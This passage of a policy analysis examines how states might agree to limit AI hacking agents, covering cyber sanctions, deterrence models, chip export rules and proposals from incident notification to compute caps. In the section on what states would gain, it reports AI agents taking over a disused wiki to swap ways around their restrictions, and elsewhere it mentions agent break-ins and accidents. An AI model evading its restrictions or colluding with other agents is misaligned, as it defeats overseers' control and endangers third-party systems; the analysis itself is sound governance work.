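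In July the EU announced its largest cyber sanctions package, described in *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), a statement from its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU publicly blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for espionage and sabotage, and acted in parallel with Britain for the first time. The package added eight people and four organisations to the cyber sanctions list, according to *Cyber-Attacks Regime* by Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board. One of the organisations was Media Land, a Russian hosting company that Britain had already sanctioned for serving criminals. The EU listed one more organisation in November, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026).

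The EU can be slow to impose sanctions. It sanctioned the Russian officers behind a 2020 attack on Estonia only in 2025 (Lausberg 2026, *Cyber sanctions*). Members are reluctant to share secret intelligence, so those that want to sanction someone often have to persuade the rest with public evidence. In Britain, the foreign ministry decides alone, and by March 2026 it had sanctioned about 82 people and 13 organisations.

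### Have the penalties changed behaviour?

The effects of sanctions seem to depend on the target. RUSI convened officials, researchers and companies in September 2025 to assess sanctions against state hackers. Participants said that Russia sometimes praises officers whom the West has sanctioned. Iranian hackers suffered more, because they lost access to Western technology and banks. North Korean hackers continued to steal cryptocurrency but had more trouble turning it into usable money. Sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect, although the threat of wider sanctions had some influence on the 2015 pledge.

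Some participants had helped to run the EU's sanctions and so had a reason to see results, but even they found little evidence that the sanctions had caused significant financial disruption, partly because the EU publishes little about the assets it freezes. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, find it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced attacks. Panellists at a discussion summarised in the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* thought the effect of public blame on behaviour was unclear and might be waning.

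Public blame can still hurt a state that breaks an agreement. CFR's *Why do states publicly attribute cyber intrusions* explains that hackers whose operation is exposed have to find out how it leaked and may have to replace their tools. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025) argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish which behaviour states reject. Neither effect is likely to outweigh a large military advantage gained by breaking the agreement.

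These penalties also followed attacks that broke, at most, voluntary norms or domestic laws. An agreement could set heavier penalties in advance. But other states would have to carry them out, and trade sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them.

### When does cheating pay?

In the simplest case, cheating does not pay when

G < p × F

where G is what the state gains by cheating, p is the chance that others catch and punish it, and F is the cost of the punishment. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

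Suppose victims notice half of all violations, identify the right state in half of those cases, and punish it 80% of the time when they do. The probability p that a violation is punished is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. If the punishment is a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from cheating is 2 units. A state that would gain 4 units by cheating will cheat, and the punishment would have to exceed 20 units to deter it.

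This can change when states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that the agreement is worth 2 units a year to the state, that it ends for good if others punish the state, and that the state values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now. The future benefits it would lose are worth 0.9 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 18 units. The expected loss from cheating rises to 0.2 × (10 + 18), or 5.6, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. But if the state expects the agreement to collapse soon and values next year's benefit at only 50%, the expected loss falls to 2.4 and cheating is worthwhile again.

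Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence because a state may be punished even if it complies. If q is the yearly chance of that, cheating raises the chance of punishment only from q to p. Mistakes also make the agreement less valuable to honest members. The condition becomes

G < (p − q) × (F + δW), with W = (V − qF) ÷ (1 − δ(1 − q))

Here V is the agreement's yearly value, δ is the weight on next year, and W is the total value of staying in the agreement and complying.

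| Illustrative case, with G = 4 and p = 20% | Punishment (F) | Expected cost of cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 10 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Repeated dealings, no mistakes | 10 | 5.6 | No |
| The same, but next year counts for only 50% | 10 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Repeated dealings, 5% chance of a mistake | 10 | 2.9 | Yes |
| The same, with a heavier punishment | 30 | 5.0 | No |
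| Repeated dealings, 10% chance of a mistake | 20 | 2.0 | Yes |

A heavier punishment can also keep honest states out of the agreement, because they might be punished by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, an honest state expects to lose more than the agreement is worth once the punishment exceeds 40 units. If the chance is 10%, that limit falls to 20 units. In this example, 20 units is too low to deter cheating, so any punishment heavy enough to deter it would also give honest states a reason to stay out.

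AI agents could make cheating states harder to catch and false accusations more likely. A cheating state's agents could imitate another country's hackers, and that country might take the blame. An accident by a company's test agent could also look like a deliberate violation. Better logs and a rule that states must investigate before retaliating would reduce mistakes, but investigations would also give a state that really was cheating more time.

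A state could also leave the agreement legally. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice for leaving a limit on AI training, about the shortest time in which a company has built a leading data centre. Four months would give other states little protection under an agreement limiting hacking agents, which a state could set up in days. Finke expects that, unless states can switch off one another's chips, their main reason to comply will be to protect their reputations.

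### Chips, remote computing and model access

The United States and its allies dominate the production of advanced AI chips, so they can refuse to sell them to a state that breaks an agreement. Such supply controls do not require a court or a hacker's arrest. They would hurt most countries that want to train large models, but would do little to the United States if it were the violator. Any violator could also keep using chips it had already installed.

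China has avoided some chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule meant to prevent this took effect on 19 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule still applies after the chips are sold, so a data centre that later takes on such customers may need a licence too. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get one.

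The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The 90-day training run described earlier needed 32,000, so it would far exceed the threshold. But if a hundred hacking agents need 32 chips, about 2,400 agents could run without reaching it. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of large models than to stopping intrusions.

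Smuggling weakens chip controls further. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which would be some 5,000 chips at about $31,000 each. The November rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass chips on, but it exempts many American companies. A buyer can still hide a Chinese owner behind a shell company.

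Developers can also deny a country access to their leading models, and can do so quickly if they host the models themselves. But customers can use false identities or intermediaries to get access. They may not need it for long, because they can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The White House accuses Moonshot AI of doing this. Customers can also use open-weight models instead. The November rule also formally removed the 2025 American control on exporting model weights.

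### Enforcement or rivalry?

A penalty deters cheating only if a state can avoid it by complying. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, even though there has been no agreement on hacking agents for China to break. The restrictions apply based on where a company is headquartered, regardless of how it uses the chips. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to develop leading AI for both military and civilian purposes. China can reasonably see the restrictions as rivalry, even if American officials also have security concerns.

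A restriction that China faces whether or not it complies adds nothing to F in the compliance condition. The United States could threaten to tighten the controls, but each time it tightened them, it would have less left to threaten. It could instead offer to relax some of them while China complied and restore them after a violation. That would give China an incentive to comply, but it would also give a rival more computing power.

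China can retaliate, too. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for chips, cars and weapons, then suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. If the United States cut off chips over an alleged violation, China could deny the charge and cut off rare earths, and other countries might see the exchange as another round of the trade dispute. An independent finding that China had broken the agreement would make the American case more credible, but the two governments have not created a body that could make such a finding.

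## Which limits would states have reason to accept?

States have most reason to accept limits that barely reduce the intelligence they can collect and that protect them from their own mistakes, such as incident warnings and human approval for destructive operations. They have much less reason to accept limits on what they can build. In February 2026, neither the United States nor China endorsed even a non-binding text on military AI, but seven months later they agreed to set up an incident channel.

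### What states would give up

Hacking gives governments secrets they could not easily get otherwise. It can also damage an enemy without an open attack. Around 2010 a program called Stuxnet destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The United States and Israel reportedly built it, as Scher and colleagues recount. In 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A state that gave up such tools would lose an option that falls between sanctions and air strikes.

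AI agents make hacking more valuable because a few operators can work on many networks at once. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive operations in June. Khalid argues that Washington can't expect China to give up a capability that American agencies are already using.

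Governments also fear falling behind. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan's call to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has described the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government wants responsible limits but does not want to be the only one bound by them.

To illustrate the dilemma, suppose two rival states each get 3 units of benefit if both accept a limit and 2 if neither does. If only one accepts, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each state does better by refusing, whatever its rival does, so both refuse and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both accepted.

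### What states would gain

The calculation changes if unrestricted AI agents also harm the state that runs them, through accidents or through tools that leak to criminals. Call that cost c, and let p be the chance that the rival keeps to the limit. Accepting the limit is better when

3p > p(4 − c) + (1 − p)(2 − c)

which simplifies to p > 2 − c. If c is 1, no amount of trust is enough. If c is 1.5, a state should accept when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply. Above 2, it should accept whatever the rival does.

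Nobody has measured c, but the accidents of 2026 suggest that it is not zero. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Khalid describes how OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and posted there about 18,000 times, exchanging ways around their restrictions. In China, Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) mentions the growing number of incidents in arguing for practical cooperation alongside competition. Lonergan adds that China's leaders see AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security.

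The US and Chinese governments also want to avoid a war that neither intended. For this reason, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, considers military AI the most tractable subject for talks between them, but it expects the talks at best to prevent crises or stop them from getting worse.

States have more reason to accept some limits than others. Keeping test agents off the open internet avoids accidents, and a state loses almost nothing by doing it. But a state that stops training stronger models may lose a military and economic advantage, so the harm avoided would have to be much larger to justify stopping.

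### Leading states, buyers and states with weak defences

The United States and China have the strongest models, so they would lose the most from limits on offensive cyber capabilities. They have more reason to support rules that keep those capabilities from other countries than rules that limit their own.

Britain estimates that about 100 countries buy hacking tools. These countries mainly want to keep their access to them. A cap on the largest training runs would have little effect on most of them at first, since they do not train such models. They would have more reason to oppose controls on model weights, because a small intelligence service can use a free model to build tools that it would otherwise have to buy.

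States with weak defences have the clearest interest in limits on attacks because they have few offensive operations to give up and many unpatched systems to protect. But they can offer the leading states little in return. Their interests in open-weight models are mixed, because these models help both attackers and small security teams.

Many governments belong to more than one group. The United States, for example, leads in AI, but some of its agencies and companies are slow to patch their software.

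### Why are there no cyber arms control agreements?

In 2018 Borghard and Lonergan, then at the US Army's cyber institute, argued that states had not agreed to limit cyber weapons because they cannot measure one another's strength, predict the effects of new tools, monitor compliance or easily punish violators.

Nuclear negotiators could count warheads and judge whether an agreement would leave the two sides balanced. Borghard and Lonergan think outsiders can judge the skill of a state's hackers more easily than the size of its cyber arsenal. But a treaty can hardly limit skill, especially when many skilled hackers do not work for governments. Nuclear technology also changed slowly enough for governments to adjust their agreements. Hacking techniques can change with almost no warning, so an agreement might be out of date before it took effect.

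Punishment is difficult even when the victim knows who is responsible. The victim may not discover the violation until long afterwards, and may lack the access it needs to hack the violator in return. It could use sanctions or military force, but would struggle to choose a proportionate response if the attack had damaged only data.

*Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* argues that the history of arms control in other fields suggests that verification problems and rapid technological change can be overcome. According to the paper, many governments cite these obstacles but also prefer to have no binding rules.

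Nuclear history supports part of this reply. The National Interest explains that better sensors led to successful agreements only when negotiators also found new ways to structure the agreements. The 1963 test ban, for instance, prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were harder to tell from earthquakes.

Cyber negotiators could likewise choose limits that suit the available evidence. They would need to compare arsenals only if they wanted to limit them. A ban on cyberattacks that shut down hospitals would require no estimate of either side's strength, and it would cover techniques not yet invented. Hospitals would also notice most violations. Borghard and Lonergan's argument is therefore much stronger against limits on capabilities than against limits on use, though their point about punishment applies to both.

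A commentary in China-US Focus, written about a year after the 2015 pledge, also favoured rules on behaviour and noted that Obama and Xi had endorsed the UN expert report containing the 2015 norms. That endorsement shows that both governments can accept such rules, but the later accusations about Volt Typhoon suggest that acceptance is not enough to ensure compliance.

### The February 2026 military AI summit

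Governments had a chance to accept very weak limits at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The closing document contained 20 non-binding principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), they included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Governments would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security".

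Of the 85 states that attended the 2026 REAIM summit, 35 endorsed its document on the day. That number had risen to 40 by late February, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean research institute RSIS. About 60 countries had endorsed each of the two earlier summit texts, according to CFR's *Military AI adoption is outpacing global cooperation*. The United States supported both of those texts, while China supported only the 2023 one. Neither country endorsed the 2026 text.

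Several people at the summit told Reuters that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said other countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Before the meeting, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* had said the United States would probably play a less active role than at earlier summits.

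The low support is good evidence that the two powers would not accept general principles on military AI in a large forum that month. It is weaker evidence about cyber limits, because some governments withheld support for reasons unrelated to the content of the principles.

The United States and China have been more willing to make promises to each other, such as their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Yet RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

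### Incident notification

The least ambitious proposal is for states to warn each other about AI incidents through a channel like the one the United States and China agreed to create. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. It is unclear whether these warnings would cover incidents in which criminals run a Chinese open-weight model in a third country.

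*Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, from the American think tank Brookings, proposes a hotline and a limited exchange of information about attempted misuse, such as prompts, patterns of behaviour and suspected aims. Scher and colleagues imagine a later stage that goes further, with yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs.

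Notification would leave states free to build, hold and use whatever they liked. Intelligence agencies might still object, because a warning can reveal what the sender's systems can do or how the sender detected a problem. AI companies might also object to reporting embarrassing accidents to a foreign government.

Negotiators could define a reportable incident fairly simply, for example as any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a network in the other country. A state could not detect every failure to report, but it would learn of some from victims within its borders. The main penalty for not reporting would be losing the other side's warnings.

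Deadlines for answering complaints would make failures easier to identify. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even 36 hours may be too long for hacking agents, since each agent in Anthropic's accidents finished in less time.

### A ban on AI-directed attacks on named targets

Khalid proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on which kinds of civilian infrastructure are off limits. Scher and colleagues suggest a "No First Use" promise as a hypothetical first stage towards their treaty. It would cover AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks and election systems.

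The promise would permit espionage, attacks on military targets and attacks that people carried out without AI. Because it would rule out only "first use", it would also permit retaliation. If a state wrongly blamed its rival for an attack on a hospital, it could consider itself free to attack the rival's hospitals. An unconditional ban would avoid this problem for hospitals, but armed forces would probably resist one that covered power grids supplying military bases.

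A useful ban on cyber operations against nuclear command systems would have to cover entry as well as disruption. If a state discovered a foreign agent in its nuclear command network, it might fear that an attack was coming, even if the agent was only copying files. Intelligence agencies would object to a ban on entry, because they want to know whether a rival is preparing to launch.

A ban on attacking a short list of targets can be defined clearly, especially if it covers all digital attacks and not only those that use AI. Victims can detect most disruption but may miss a quiet intrusion into a command network. Enforcement would depend on identifying the attacker, which is slow and uncertain.

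### Human approval for destructive operations

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding is the closest thing to an official proposal for human approval. Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have produced similar ideas. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that both groups accepted human oversight or control of AI-enabled weapons and saw a need for a shared glossary. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* calls giving up military AI altogether "unachievable" and recommends agreeing on boundaries for its use.

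A rule requiring a person to approve attacks by AI agents would still let a state destroy anything it could otherwise lawfully attack. Agents could continue to spy without approval. Commanders who wanted to attack many networks at once might object to the delay, as might defenders who wanted agents to disable an attacker's servers automatically.

If a rule required an officer to approve destructive cyberattacks, negotiators would have to define "destructive". Wiping a company's computers clearly qualifies, but encrypting its files or cutting off its internet connection might not. Negotiators would also have to decide what each approval covers. Under a loosely worded rule, an officer could approve 500 targets with one signature, without exercising much judgement.

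Outsiders could rarely check compliance, because malware does not show whether anyone approved its use. An accused government could produce an approval record, but the record could be forged. The rule's main strength is that commanders already have a reason to follow it, since few would want an agent to start a war without their permission. Following it would give a state some protection from its own mistakes even if its rival cheated.

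### Early access to new models for defenders

Project Glasswing, a company programme, gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. A similar agreement between states could require developers to give software makers and national response teams access to a powerful new model for a fixed period before its general release. The rule would delay releases without preventing them.

Scher and colleagues' analysis supports such a delay. They expect a period in which AI can attack critical infrastructure that defenders have not yet secured, even if defenders can eventually secure all of it.

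AI companies could object that a competitor outside the agreement would release its model first. Governments would worry about who received access, because a national response team may work closely with that country's hackers. The reported plans for Mythos at the National Security Agency illustrate the concern. The United States would be especially reluctant to give Chinese teams early access, and China would have the same worry about American teams. The rule might work better if developers gave access mainly to the makers of software that both countries use.

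This proposal does well on two of the tests. The agreement could name the recipients and the number of days, and the recipients would know if they had not received access. But it would need a way to decide which models count as powerful. Governments could enforce the rule on their own companies through national law, although no law could make a software user install the resulting fixes.

States with weak defences would benefit if they used software that the early recipients repaired. To repair locally built software, they would need their own access and enough skilled people to use it.

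### Joint controls on transferring weights

Existing proposals for cooperation on model safety do not go as far as controlling the transfer of weights to reduce hacking risks. Brookings suggests common guardrails against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, so that criminals cannot choose the country with the least restrictive models. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to develop standards for open-weight models, but only for risks such as biological weapons.

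A joint control could require government approval before a company published or exported the weights of a model with strong hacking capabilities. Companies could still sell access to the model on their own servers and publish weaker models. China would give up more than the United States, because its companies publish the most capable open weights while the leading American companies keep theirs private. China might therefore ask for access to chips or American models in return. Small security teams and buyers of hacking tools would also be worse off. The United States has just removed its control on exporting weights.

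A control on sharing AI models that can hack would require a measure of hacking ability, which would have all the problems of test scores. States could check compliance more easily when models are published than when they are transferred privately. Punishment could discourage future releases, but it could not undo a release that had already happened, so officials would have to test each model before its developer published it.

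### Caps on frontier development

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the most ambitious limit. They want to prevent superintelligence, which they fear could cause human extinction, and treat cyberattacks as a lesser danger. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restrict research that would make AI more capable. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and either country could veto decisions.

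People could still run existing models, including hacking agents. Further training of an existing model would be illegal only above 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning a model on 10 billion tokens of exploits and attack records, as in the earlier example, takes 3 × 10²² operations, which is below that limit but would still need approval. Fine-tuning it on 3 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10²¹ operations and would not need approval.

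The draft would let members use cyber operations as a last resort to sabotage forbidden AI projects, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Governments would therefore have a reason to keep their hackers and exploits.

The training cap is clearly defined, and inspectors could probably detect large violations. Members could punish a violation with sanctions or, in extreme cases, military force. The main obstacle is getting states to accept the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that the United States would give up its lead. Other countries might also resist letting two rivals control the agreement.

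Finke mentions restricting systems that can carry out cyberattacks at a certain level of capability, which would address hacking more directly than a compute cap. Finke prefers the cap because nobody has yet defined such a level in a way that developers could not game.

The exit terms also affect whether a state would join. Scher and colleagues' treaty would have no end date, but a member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other states could still attack its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

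Finke proposes a five-year agreement that would be much easier to leave. A new organisation would use the five years to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke includes the right to withdraw early mainly because a country outside the agreement might catch up.

Strict exit terms would reassure members that a rival could not leave and quickly resume training, but they would also make joining riskier. If the treaty had a fixed term, companies that expected the cap to end could spend the final years preparing to expand. There is little historical evidence that formal terms can stop a determined state from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and continued its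 weapons programme despite sanctions.

| Proposal | What states would give up | Can they define it? | Can they check it? | Can they enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Some secrecy about accidents | Yes, with an agreed threshold | Partly, through victims | Weakly, by withholding warnings |
| Ban on attacking named targets | Some wartime options | Yes, if the list is short | Usually for disruption, less often for intrusion | Only if they can identify the attacker |
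| Human approval for destructive operations | Some speed | Partly | Rarely | Mostly through self-interest |
| Early access for defenders | Faster releases and some control over access | Yes, apart from deciding which models count | Yes, through the recipients | Yes, over their own companies |
| Joint controls on weights | Free release of the strongest open models | With difficulty | Publication yes, private transfers rarely | They cannot undo a release |
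| Caps on frontier development | More capable future models | Yes, with a compute threshold | Probably, for large runs | Possibly, at high cost |
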